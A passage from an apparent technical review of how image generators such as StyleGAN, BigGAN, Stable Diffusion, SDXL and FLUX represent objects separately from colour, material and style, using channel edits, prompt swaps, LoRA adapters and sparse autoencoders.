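None of the 3,040 channels for colour output was local. When Wu and colleagues disturbed large groups of them at random, the colours changed but not the shapes. The effect was mostly at the centre of the main object in the coarse layers, usually covered the whole object in the middle layers, and covered the whole picture in the fine layers.

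### Separate variables or one variable per pair

A channel that changes only the bed's look passes the specificity test, but it also ties appearance to one class. A network that generates ten kinds of furniture in five materials could use 15 variables, ten for the kinds and five for the materials, or it could use 50, one for each pair, such as "wooden bed" or "wooden table". In either network, an experimenter might be able to turn a metal bed into a wooden one without changing the table. Only the 15-variable network uses the same variable for wood in both beds and tables.

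The local channels seem to represent pairs of an object and a property, or at least properties that apply to only one class of object. For example, Wu and colleagues found that the same channel controlled both black and blond hair, so the network represents these colours as two ends of one scale, but that scale applies only to hair.

However, the method for finding local channels would miss most shared variables. A channel for wood that changed the bed in one room and a wardrobe in the next would not affect a consistent region, so the method would not count it as local. The bedroom model has 4,955 channels besides the 421 local ones, and some of these may control a property across several classes.

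The network's design also makes channels tied to a class more likely. Because a style channel is one number for the whole picture, raising a general "wood" channel would tend to affect all the wood in the room. To change the bed alone with a single number, the network needs a unit whose map is mostly active on beds. The feature maps don't have this restriction, since one map could show where the bed is and another where there is wood, and later layers could combine the two at each position. Local style channels are therefore only weak evidence that the feature maps also have a variable for each pair of object and appearance.

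The findings on whole scenes better fit the idea that generators represent what an object is separately from how it looks. The lighting could change while the furniture stayed the same, and changing the colour-output channels altered colours but not shapes. But these are mostly properties of the whole scene rather than of individual objects, such as the wood grain of a bed.

One way to test whether beds and tables share a variable for wood would be to fit a "wood" direction to pictures in which the beds are wooden or metal and the tables are always glass, then apply it to new rooms at the attribute layers. If the tables became wooden as well, the network would have a shared variable. The tables have to be glass in the fitting pictures because furniture in real rooms tends to match, so a direction fitted to ordinary bedrooms would change the tables even without a shared variable.

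Many properties also don't have a channel of their own. Wu and colleagues examined the 30 most relevant channels for each of 26 facial attributes and found that 16 of the attributes had at least one channel that controlled them cleanly on its own. The other ten included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". How young a face looks depends on wrinkles, grey hair and other features, some of which did have their own channels.

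Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, used a different search method and also found that some attributes need more channels than others. One channel was enough to change lipstick, while eyeglasses needed several. In one analysis, they measured how strongly each of the 9,088 channels affected the mouth. The top 200 accounted for 40.6% of the total effect, so the effect was concentrated but extended well beyond a few channels.

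### Transferring the look of one part

Collins and colleagues took style channel values from one picture and put them into another, instead of looking for a variable. They first grouped positions in a 32 by 32 layer by the similarity of their activity. The groups corresponded well to eyes, noses and mouths in faces and to beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. The researchers then measured how much each channel contributed to each group.

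To give the bed in a target picture $S$ the look of the bed in a reference picture $R$, they mixed the two sets of style channels:

$$s_c^{\text{new}} = s_c^{S} + q_c\,(s_c^{R} - s_c^{S}).$$

The weight $q_c$ is 1 for channels that contribute mostly to beds and 0 for channels that mostly affect other things. If a bed channel has the value 1 in the target and 3 in the reference, it becomes 3, while a window channel keeps its target value. A budget limits the chosen channels' total effect outside the bed.

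The bed took on the look of the reference bed even when the two rooms had very different viewpoints. Copying a patch of activations from one picture to the other would have copied the viewpoint too. This suggests that StyleGAN represents the look of a bed to some extent separately from its position and the viewpoint. That is a form of invariance, but the experiment doesn't show that look is separate from class, because the values were transferred between two beds. Transferring them from a blanket to curtains would have tested that.

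The transfers sometimes changed areas outside the edited part. Across 50,000 faces, edits to the eyes and mouth stayed largely in place, but editing the nose slightly changed other parts of the face. In one bedroom, editing the bed also changed a picture on the wall. Collins and colleagues attribute these side effects to correlations that the generator learned from photographs. The edits also raised the FID from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. FID may not be a sensitive check here, since another method that produced visibly misaligned faces also scored 5.4.

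### Exchanging groups of channels between pictures

In an earlier paper, *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) exchanged the full feature maps of a group of units, including where the units were active. They generated two pictures and combined the activity of a group $E$ from the second with the activity of all other units from the first. The later layers then turned the mixture into a hybrid picture.

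Their definition of a module explains when this should work. Let $V_E$ be the set of values that the group takes in normal operation and $V_{\bar E}$ the same for the other units. The group is modular if every combination of the two can occur:

$$V = V_E \times V_{\bar E}.$$

Suppose a group of units for the bed has ten possible states and the remaining units also have ten. If the group is modular, all 100 combinations can occur, so any hybrid is a picture the generator could have made without the edit. But if wooden beds only occur in rooms with wooden floors, some combinations are missing, and inserting a wooden bed into a tiled room puts the network in a state it doesn't normally reach.

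Besserve and colleagues found their groups without labels. They exchanged one unit at a time, recorded which pixels changed on average, and grouped units that affected similar areas. In a variational autoencoder, a type of generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing images, this gave groups for the face, the hair and the background. When they repeated the grouping on overlapping samples of units, more than 90% of the shared units were assigned to the same group. Exchanging a group replaced the corresponding part of the picture, so a hybrid could have one person's facial features and another's hair.

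These groups separate parts of the picture from one another rather than an object from its appearance. The grouping also relies on position. In aligned portraits, the pixels near the centre are nearly always face. In a DCGAN trained on the same photographs, one group combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head. Its hybrids still looked good, so a picture can look plausible even when the groups don't match what people would call parts.

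Besserve and colleagues measured the quality of hybrids from another face generator, BEGAN. They scaled the FID so that the distance between ordinary generated faces and photographs was 1. The hybrids were slightly further from the photographs, at 1.02 to 1.16, and within 0.10 of the ordinary generated faces. They had to exchange units in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect, which suggests that one layer alone did not control the features.

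The most relevant results come from BigGAN, a generator that draws a thousand kinds of object and receives the desired class as an input. In hybrids of a rooster and an ostrich, the background changed while the object stayed very similar. One hybrid of a koala and a teddy bear showed a teddy bear in a tree. Another had the texture of a teddy bear, the colour of a koala and an indoor background with wood. If colour can pass from one class to another without the texture, at least some colour variables are not tied to a single class.

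This is the best evidence for shared variables in the swapping experiments, but it is limited. The pictures were selected, and koalas and teddy bears have similar shapes. BigGAN also feeds the class label and the random numbers into each of its 12 blocks. The published exchanges were made at the seventh block, so the later blocks still received information about the objects directly, which may have influenced which features survived the exchange.

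### Texture that stays behind when the object moves

Even a network with separate variables for an object and its fur has to attach the fur to the object. Karras and colleagues showed that StyleGAN2 often fails to do this. When they changed the code gradually so that an animal's head moved, many of the hairs stayed at the same pixels, which they call texture sticking. The coarse features mostly controlled whether a region had fine detail, but not exactly where each detail went.

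To keep a hair at a fixed pixel, the network needs information about that pixel's position. One source is the edges of the image, which the network processes differently from the interior. Another is the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at fixed positions. A less obvious source is aliasing, in which a grid too coarse for some detail shows a false pattern instead.

Copying values to enlarge a feature map from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 positions, for example, gives later layers information about position. Each old value fills a two-by-two block, so later layers can distinguish odd columns from even ones. The same happens at every enlargement, and a network can combine these signals to compute exact coordinates. Better filters weaken the signals, but training can amplify even faint ones. Functions that clip negative values, which networks apply after most layers, create sharp corners and so add more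 detail that is too fine for the grid to represent.

Karras and colleagues fixed the problem in a new generator, StyleGAN3, by treating each feature map as a continuous surface that the grid samples. They computed a margin around the picture to keep its edges out of view, removed the noise and used much stronger filters when enlarging. They applied the clipping functions on a temporarily finer grid and filtered the result before returning to the original one. They replaced the fixed starting grid with smooth waves, which can shift by any distance.

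To measure the effect, they shifted the starting waves and generated a picture, then compared it with the original picture shifted by the same distance. The score is

$$\text{EQ-T} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{2^2}{\text{mean squared difference}},$$

where 2 is the range of pixel values, from −1 to 1. For faces that were not aligned, the score rose from 15.89 decibels in StyleGAN2 with the new input to 61.69 in the repaired version. Converted back, the typical error fell from about 16% of the range to about 0.08%.

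No single change was enough. In tests on smaller images, removing the noise alone barely changed the score, from 16.23 to 15.81. The complete repair raised it to 63.01, and putting the noise back lowered it to 24.46. The network evidently used any information about position that remained.

StyleGAN2 and the repaired generator had nearly the same FID on the unaligned faces, 3.79 and 3.67, so the still pictures would not have revealed the difference between them. Hair moved with the head in the repaired generator but often stuck to the screen in StyleGAN2. This is a real case of two networks that make about equally good still pictures by different means, like the door generators imagined at the start.

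The result also shows a gap in the test for local channels. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a large portrait, so a channel for fur could overlap with the animal in every image and count as local even if each hair stayed at the same pixel while the animal moved. To show that a variable represents an object's appearance, researchers therefore need to move the object and check that the detail moves with it.

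In the repaired generator, some feature maps now encoded position as well as the strength of a feature. They contained wave-like patterns that served as a coordinate system on the object's surface, so the network could place detail relative to the face instead of the image frame. The network developed these coordinates on its own during training, once the other clues to position were gone. They keep detail attached to the object, but they don't show whether different classes share a variable for fur, since a network with separate patterns for cat fur and dog fur could move both correctly.

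The repair was imperfect. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports bands resembling the new internal patterns in the skin texture of nearly every StyleGAN3 sample examined. In the faces that Karras and colleagues generated from aligned photographs, the teeth still failed to move correctly when the head turned. They suspect that the discriminator, which they had not changed, was the cause. If it learned to rate images as more realistic when front teeth appeared at certain pixels, the generator would learn to put them there, even though its own layers were no longer biased towards any position.

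## Locating objects and style in diffusion models

A GAN runs each of its layers once per picture, while a diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, often 15 to 50 times, on input that contains less noise each time. Nothing in the training objective keeps a unit's role fixed across these steps, so the same unit might respond to the rough position of a door at step 3 and the grain of its planks at step 30.

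The prompt also enters the model in many places. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which many early studies examined, is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its grid of positions from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8 and then enlarges it back to 64 by 64. Cross-attention supplies the prompt at 16 layers, so an experimenter who removes the word "door" from one layer leaves it in the other 15. Self-attention layers then spread information across the image by giving each position a weighted mix of the activity at all positions.

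Many newer generators, such as FLUX, are diffusion transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks that keep the grid the same size throughout. If objects and colours still depend on different blocks, grid size can't be the reason, though it could be in GANs.

### When the main object appears

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested how early in generating a picture Stable Diffusion represents the layout of the scene. They generated pictures in 15 steps and labelled the finished pictures with two other networks, one that outlines the most eye-catching object and one that estimates how near each part of the scene is. After removing unsuitable pictures, they had 246 for fitting and 371 for testing.

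They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activity of all units at a position. From one self-attention layer at one step, a probe had to predict whether each position would show the main object in the finished picture. Another probe predicted depth. The score for the object is the Dice coefficient, a relative of IoU:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

| Activity used by the probes | Step | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
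|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Image network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Network that converts between pixels and the compressed grid | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Network that converts between pixels and the compressed grid | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A Dice score of 0.85 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.74. The probe could outline the object by the second step, when the picture still looked like noise and the labelling network found no object in it. The depth-estimation network failed on the unfinished pictures until step 11.

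To test for causal control, Chen and colleagues shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same and, during the first five steps, adjusted the self-attention activity until the probe predicted the shifted outline. The objects in the new pictures matched the shifted outlines with a median Dice of 0.69. The original pictures already scored 0.46 because a large object overlaps its own shifted outline. For example, a 300-pixel square moved 100 pixels right and 100 down still scores 0.44. Shifting the depth map similarly reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. Interventions at later steps did not move the object effectively.

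The same probe worked for people, vehicles, furniture and animals, so it evidently uses a direction that represents "the main object is here" across many classes and appearances. This direction represents an object's location but not its identity. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each denoising step, so it remains unclear whether any one direction keeps its meaning as the noise is removed. They also used the original picture as their baseline, rather than a picture generated with an equally large random change to the model's activity.

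### Different prompts for different blocks

Researchers can test which layers respond to which words by giving some layers one prompt and the rest another. In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave the coarse layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "green lizard" and the fine layers "red cube". The network drew a red lizard, and when they swapped the prompts, it drew a green cube.

The signal for "red" came from a prompt about a red cube but also turned a lizard red, so the network can use one colour signal for different classes of object. The experiments on StyleGAN had left open whether a network could do this. However, the prompt already contained "red" as a separate word, so the image network only had to preserve the separation between colour and object.

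In a larger test, Voynov and colleagues used 64 pairs of prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting" and "red house, vector art". They gave every layer the first prompt, then switched more and more layers to the second, from coarse to fine. They used CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, to measure how well each picture matched the words. Switching the coarse layers was enough to change the object. The colour changed only when the fine layers had switched too, and the artistic style changed gradually in between. Voynov and colleagues note that this order resembles the one in StyleGAN.

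In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on FLUX, which has 57 blocks. The first 19 process text and image with separate weights, and the other 38 process them together. Because FLUX updates the text vectors at every block, they first ran the network on each of two prompts separately, then copied the second prompt's text vectors into chosen blocks of a run with the first prompt. In one set, the prompts differed only in the object, and in another they differed only in a colour. Each test used 100 images.

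| Blocks given the second prompt | Pictures with the new object | Pictures with the new colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

This is a double dissociation between words for objects and words for colours, and it is clearer than any in the GAN studies. But Yang and colleagues tested only colour, although they call the second property "style". They also tested object and colour in separate sets of pictures, and when a dog became a car, they did not measure whether the car kept the dog's colour.

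The text vectors swapped in at block 20 have already passed through blocks 1 to 19 in their own run. Those blocks may do much of their processing on the text, so the zeros in the first row do not show that they are inactive.

### Disagreements about where style is

Several studies have looked for blocks that control style in SDXL, a larger U-Net. In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) used an add-on that feeds a reference picture's CLIP features into the network, and examined what each attention block contributed. A block just after the middle of the network transferred colour, material and atmosphere, and one just before the middle transferred spatial layout. Wang and colleagues say it is subjective whether layout counts as part of style.

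B-LoRA, a method from the same year, trains small adapters on two blocks of SDXL. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a weight matrix $W$ and leaves the original numbers unchanged:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With four columns in $B$ and four rows in $A$, the correction needs only 8,000. B-LoRA trains both adapters on a single picture. One can then load the fourth block's adapter to reproduce the picture's content, or the fifth's to reproduce its style.

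In *DuoLoRA*, Roy, Borse and colleagues (2025) doubt that these two blocks generalise and propose a broader division by grid size. They scaled down the output of SDXL's low-resolution blocks for the prompt "A cat on a chair in the style of impressionism". At low scales, the picture had the style but no cat, and the cat appeared as they raised the scale.

| Study | Generator | Content | Style | Measure |
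|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voynov and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | coarse layers | fine layers for colour, all layers for artistic style | different prompts, CLIP similarity |
| B-LoRA | SDXL | block 4 | block 5 | adapters trained on one picture |
| Wang and colleagues | SDXL | last attention block before the middle (layout) | second attention block after the middle | features of a reference picture, judged by eye |
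| Roy and colleagues | SDXL | low-resolution blocks | high-resolution blocks | scaled outputs, example pictures |
| Yang and colleagues | FLUX | blocks 20–29 | blocks 30–57 (colour) | different prompts, object detector and vision-language model |

The studies of SDXL disagree about the style block that Wang and colleagues found. It lies where the grid is still coarse, so the rule by Roy and colleagues would make it a content block. The studies may disagree because they used different interventions. Feeding features into one block shows that it is sufficient to transfer a style, whereas scaling down a group of blocks shows that the group is necessary for a cat to appear. The same block could transfer a style and also belong to the group needed for the cat.

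The cat may also have disappeared only because its outline is more fragile than loose brushwork, as with the door outlines and wood grain in the first section. The example gives only half of a double dissociation. Roy and colleagues then built the division into their training by penalising adapters that go against it, so the trained adapters' success can't confirm the division.

"Content" also has several meanings in the table. For Voynov and colleagues and in the test on FLUX, it is the class named in the prompt. For Wang and colleagues, the nearest equivalent is layout. In B-LoRA, content is everything the adapter can reproduce about one pictured subject, including its individual identity.

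### What a trained adapter can show

Even if an adapter carries a style after training, the block may not have carried styles before. Training changes whatever weights will reduce the error, and colour can presumably be changed from many places in a network. Similarly, in the experiments on erasing concepts, training randomly chosen neurons suppressed a concept fairly well.

Some evidence suggests that the blocks themselves differ in whether they handle subject or style. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) trains adapters on several blocks with the same style picture. The adapter on block B2 learns the picture's subject and the one on block B3 learns its style, so the method discards the B2 adapter and keeps the other. There would be no reason to expect this division if any block could carry style equally well.

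But the division is far from complete. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) reports that B-LoRA's split is coarse and that its adapters could not recover a subject's unstylised appearance. If the content block had carried only the subject, loading that block's adapter alone after training on a watercolour of a cat should have produced an ordinary cat. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) found that content also leaks into the style adapter. It suggests that this happens because adapters trained together can both learn features relevant to style and content, and because training to predict the noise draws the style adapter towards local detail.

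Later methods often force the separation of content and style. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) restricts the training of content and style to different layers. *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair* (2024) fixes the matrices $A_{\text{content}}$ and $A_{\text{style}}$ so that all their rows are at right angles to one another. An input along a row of $A_{\text{content}}$ then gives zero when multiplied by $A_{\text{style}}$, so each adapter responds to its own part of the activity. These designs may make better pictures, but they partly impose the separation, so it is weak evidence about how the original network represents content and style.

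Yang and colleagues tried both methods on FLUX. Exchanging the prompt at blocks 20 to 29 changed the class every time. But when they trained adapters on a particular subject and loaded only those for the content blocks, the subject often lost its identity or structure. Adding the adapters of blocks 30, 31 and 32 one by one restored more of the subject and brought in more of the original style. The content blocks are therefore enough to determine the class but not to reproduce a particular subject, presumably because part of what distinguishes one dog from another is its colour and markings.

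Yang and colleagues reduced the leak by giving the adapters of blocks 30 and 31 half the rank and twice the scale. When they combined this with a second change, a vision-language model chose their content pictures in 67.5% of comparisons and those from ordinary adapters on the same blocks in 17.5%. The comparisons also included pictures from B-LoRA and UnZipLoRA, which both use the older SDXL.

### Weights for one particular cat

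In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) claimed to find "concept neurons" for individual subjects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. These neurons are single weights in the attention layers, not units with feature maps. Setting them to zero makes the subject appear, whereas zeroing the tree units of a GAN removed trees.

The method starts from a few pictures of a subject, such as a particular cat, and a made-up name for it. The loss $L$ measures how badly the network reconstructs these pictures when the prompt contains the name. A further term keeps the network able to draw other cats. If a weight $\theta$ shrinks to zero, the loss becomes approximately

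$$L(0) \approx L(\theta) - \theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

Reducing a weight from 0.2 to zero when the slope is 0.5 lowers the loss by about 0.1. The approximation holds only for small changes, so Liu and colleagues recompute the slope several times as the weight shrinks and add up the results. They set every weight whose total exceeds a threshold to zero.

Drawing one subject required zeroing an average of 1.32% of the attention weights, and drawing four together required zeroing 7.01%. The zeroed network could draw the subject in new scenes. Its pictures matched their prompts slightly better than those from DreamBooth, which retrains the whole network (0.361 against 0.344 in CLIP similarity). They resembled the subject about as closely (0.725 against 0.731). When Liu and colleagues zeroed the weights for a cat and for a wooden pot together, the network drew both.

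The neurons have been described as well disentangled because, in one layer, the cat and the pot shared only 2.42% of their weights. But two small random sets also overlap very little. If each set contained a random 1.32% of the layer, they would share about 0.7% of their combined weights. Assuming the layer is typical, the observed overlap is more than three times what chance would give.

The search is also a form of training. In the version that Liu and colleagues use in practice, every weight gets a multiplier, gradient descent adjusts the multipliers, and the weights whose multipliers fall furthest become zero. The procedure should work equally well for a cat born after the network's training ended, which no weight could have stored beforehand. *Cones* shows that a sparse change is enough for a network to draw a new individual in scenes described in words, but not that the original network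 had a set of neurons for each individual it could draw.

### Names of individuals and classes in transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks of an unmodified network that matter to a name. Their data cover six kinds of concept, including 1,108 artists' styles, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities, 20 places and 40 animals. For each block, they measured how much the words of a name add to the image. For word $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

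$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_h a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \right\|.$$

An attention layer has several parallel parts called heads. In head $h$, $a$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the word, $v$ is the vector the word supplies, and $W_o$ converts that vector into a change in the image activity. A word with a high attention weight can therefore still contribute little if its vector is short.

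Zarei and colleagues averaged these contributions over many prompts and ranked the blocks. They then generated an image from the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert", but gave the highest-ranked blocks "a character walking through a desert" instead. If Batman disappeared from the image, the network had depended on his name at those blocks.

In SANA, a small set of blocks had the largest effect for most concepts, while in PixArt-α the important blocks were more spread out. In FLUX, intervening on two of the 57 blocks was enough to noticeably reduce how closely images matched copyrighted characters. Characters, places and celebrities disappeared more readily than animals. Zarei and colleagues take this as a sign that FLUX spreads its knowledge of animals over more blocks.

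This may reflect a difference between individuals and classes. Or the concepts that were easy to localise may be those with a specific appearance, since Batman is largely his mask and cape, and a landmark is one building with a fixed look. Redundancy is another possible explanation, as it was for the tables that survived ablation. Many blocks may each be able to supply "panther" on their own.

Different prompts may explain why the result for animals differs from that of Yang and colleagues, who found that ten blocks of FLUX controlled the object completely. Yang and colleagues gave those blocks the name of a rival object, while Zarei and colleagues gave theirs a neutral phrase. If the remaining blocks receive "a panther", a neutral phrase like "an animal" is compatible with it, but a rival name like "a car" is not. The two studies may also have intervened on different blocks. To distinguish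 between these explanations, a study could use the same animals and give blocks 20 to 29 a neutral phrase in one test and a rival name in another.

Artists' styles also varied in how many blocks they required. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, changing the prompt at four blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of artists. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed ones, but this is tentative because they relied on GPT-4o to find a pattern in lists of artists grouped by number of blocks. The block counts make it unlikely that PixArt-α has one block for style in general.

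To check the ranking, Zarei and colleagues tried every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best run reduced a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767. The six highest-ranked blocks reduced it to 0.778, which is about 86% of that reduction, and finding them took a fraction of the computation. But the search found a more effective set even though it was restricted to adjacent blocks, so the blocks where a word contributes most are not always the ones that affect the output most.

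They also retrained PixArt-α to draw a particular dog by changing only the nine blocks that contributed most to "dog". The network then followed prompts better and kept other dog breeds more distinct than it did after retraining all 28 blocks. This might be because the chosen blocks represent dogs, or because training fewer blocks does less damage. Retraining nine random blocks would distinguish between these explanations.

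### Details that the prompt leaves open

A prompt for "a door" doesn't specify the material, but the picture must show one. Exchanging prompts can't test how the model determines such details. This case is the closest to a GAN, where random numbers determine everything. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied these details in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, using prompts like "a photo of a person". They used a classifier to label each finished picture, for example as showing a man or a woman, and trained linear probes to predict the label from each layer's activity, averaged over the image.

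In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes were most accurate near the middle of the network, and clearly more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues explain that the prompt contains no word for gender, so the difference in gender must come from the starting noise. They suggest that self-attention combines hints from different parts of the picture, such as hair in one place and lipstick in another.

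They tested this by adding the probe's direction $s$ to the activity $H$ of a few selected layers,

$$H' = H + \alpha s,$$

and choosing at random, for each batch, whether to push towards "man" or "woman". An effective push should make the two equally common. The measure is the distance between the actual shares and equal shares. It was 0.564 in the original network, which corresponds to about 90% of one gender. Steering after cross-attention reduced it to 0.365, or about 76%, and steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085, or about 56%. The results for age and race pointed the same way.

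Zaleska and colleagues also argue that choices the prompt leaves open involve a different mechanism from explicit instructions. On new pictures, probes distinguished the activity behind a man who appeared by default from the activity behind a man the prompt requested with 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy for other attributes ranged from 57% to 89%. But a different prompt should leave some trace in the activity even if both cases involve the same variable for gender. The steering results favour a shared variable, because directions fitted on explicit prompts balanced the genders about as well as those fitted on open ones, with distances of 0.087 and 0.089 respectively.

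In an experiment on SDXL, Zaleska and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces one of three men. They steered 100 pictures towards Barack Obama and included a control with random layers.

| Layers steered | Pictures that showed Obama | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
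| all 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering the selected layers clearly had more effect than steering random ones, though about half of the pictures showed Obama even when random layers were steered. Some of the original pictures presumably showed him already, so the effect of steering is smaller than these percentages.

Most of these attributes describe people, and averaging the activity over the image discards information about which object an attribute belongs to. A more relevant test for doors would be to fit a direction for "wood or metal" on images generated from the prompt "a photo of a door", then add that direction while the network generates "a photo of a table". If the table came out wooden, that would suggest that doors and tables share a variable for material, even when the prompt names no material.

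## Sparse features that stand for objects or styles

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a name first, such as "tree", "man" or "lighting", and then looked for the units, layers or directions that matched it. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a network's activity into thousands of directions without using labels, and researchers name the directions afterwards. If an image generator has one direction for "door" and another for "wood", the method may find both without researchers searching for either.

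### More concepts than units

In the generator of kitchen images, 445 of the 512 units in one layer matched no label, possibly because the network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes it as a hypothesis and as the core assumption behind sparse autoencoders.

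A layer with two units can hold three concepts by giving each its own direction. For example, "door" could be (1, 0), "tree" (−0.5, 0.87) and "lamp" (−0.5, −0.87), which point as far apart as possible. Multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in a concept's direction and adding the results gives the reading for that concept.

| Present at this position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Door reading | Tree reading | Lamp reading |
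|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| tree | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| lamp | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| door and tree | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept on its own has a reading of 1, and a negative reading means that the concept is absent. When two concepts occur at the same position, each has a reading of 0.5, and when all three do, each has a reading of 0. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together at the same position.

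Someone searching for highly active units would label unit 1 "door" and unit 2 "tree" but find no unit for lamps, although the layer represents lamps just as well as doors. Zeroing unit 2 to remove trees would also damage lamps, because a tree and a lamp would both become (−0.5, 0).

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity of a larger one. Its encoder turns the activity $x$ at one position into a much longer list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds $x$ from the few that remain:

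$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i f_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the top-k rule keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients. The sparse features are the vectors $f_i$, each of which is a direction in the activity of the larger network. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b$ and all the $f_i$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over millions of positions.

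In this example, the features are the three directions above, the encoder uses the same directions, and $b = 0$ and $k = 1$. For the activity (0.9, 0.2), the encoder computes 0.90 for "door", −0.28 for "tree" and −0.62 for "lamp". Only the value for "door" is kept, so the code for this position is "door" at strength 0.9. The decoder rebuilds (0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04.

The formula has no term for what the pictures show, so the features match doors or trees only if such things recur often enough that giving each its own direction is an efficient way to reconstruct the activity.

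### What four blocks of SDXL Turbo add

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They chose the four of its 11 cross-attention blocks that affect the picture most. Each autoencoder learned to reconstruct one block's output minus its input, so its features describe what that block adds. They generated a picture in one step for each of 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million training vectors per block, since each picture has 16 by 16 positions. The best autoencoders had 5,120 features, of which 160 could be active at a position.

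To switch a feature on or off, Surkov and colleagues change the block's update $\Delta$ at position $(i,j)$:

$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + A_{ij} f.$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is positive where a user paints the feature in and negative where the user removes it. This resembles painting with GAN units, except that each button controls a learned direction, and finding that direction doesn't require a segmentation network.

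The evaluation used 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes". The network generates an image for each prompt from the same noise. The method then finds the features that differ most between the two animals, subtracts the bunny's features from the bunny image and adds the pig's. A good edit brings the image closer to the new prompt and changes little else.

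In eight of nine kinds of edit, editing sparse features achieved more for the same amount of change than editing single neurons or swapping the block's whole activity inside the object's outline. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture, probably because the prompt still named it.

| Block | Proposed role | Edits for which it supplied the most features |
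|---|---|---|
| last before the middle | composition | none |
| middle | unclear, perhaps more abstract | none |
| first after the middle | local detail | changing, adding or deleting an object; changing its content or pose |
| second after the middle | colour, texture and style | changing colour, material, background or style |

The last of these is the block that, according to Wang and colleagues, transfers colour and material from a reference picture, so two quite different methods give consistent results for it. Because all four blocks have the same grid, the broad division by grid size that Roy and colleagues propose can't explain the difference between the two blocks after the middle.

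Material is a local property, so this division concerns the look of an object as well as the style of a picture. But the last column counts which features differ between two pictures, not how much each block's features change the result. The composition block's features had strong effects when people used them for painting, yet the method rarely selected them, because two pictures with the same noise and nearly the same prompt have much the same composition. The pairs also keep the object the same when the material changes, so the count can't show whether a wooden door and a wooden table share a feature for wood.

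The features carried over to generation with more steps. The autoencoders were trained only on activity from one-step generation, but they reconstructed activity nearly as well in four-step SDXL Turbo and across 20 steps of SDXL, which has different weights. After the first few steps, mostly the same features stayed active from one step to the next. This makes it less likely that a feature changes its role as the noise disappears, although a feature could stay active and still have a different effect later.

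### A style feature that needs the right prompt

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX. At first, more than 99% of the features never became active, because a few dimensions held most of the variation in the network's activity. Rescaling the activity so that every dimension varied equally reduced the share of inactive features to below 30%.

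They then had a vision-language model write a description of the pictures that most activated each feature and judge which other pictures fitted it. Sparse features did better on this test than the network's own neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well.

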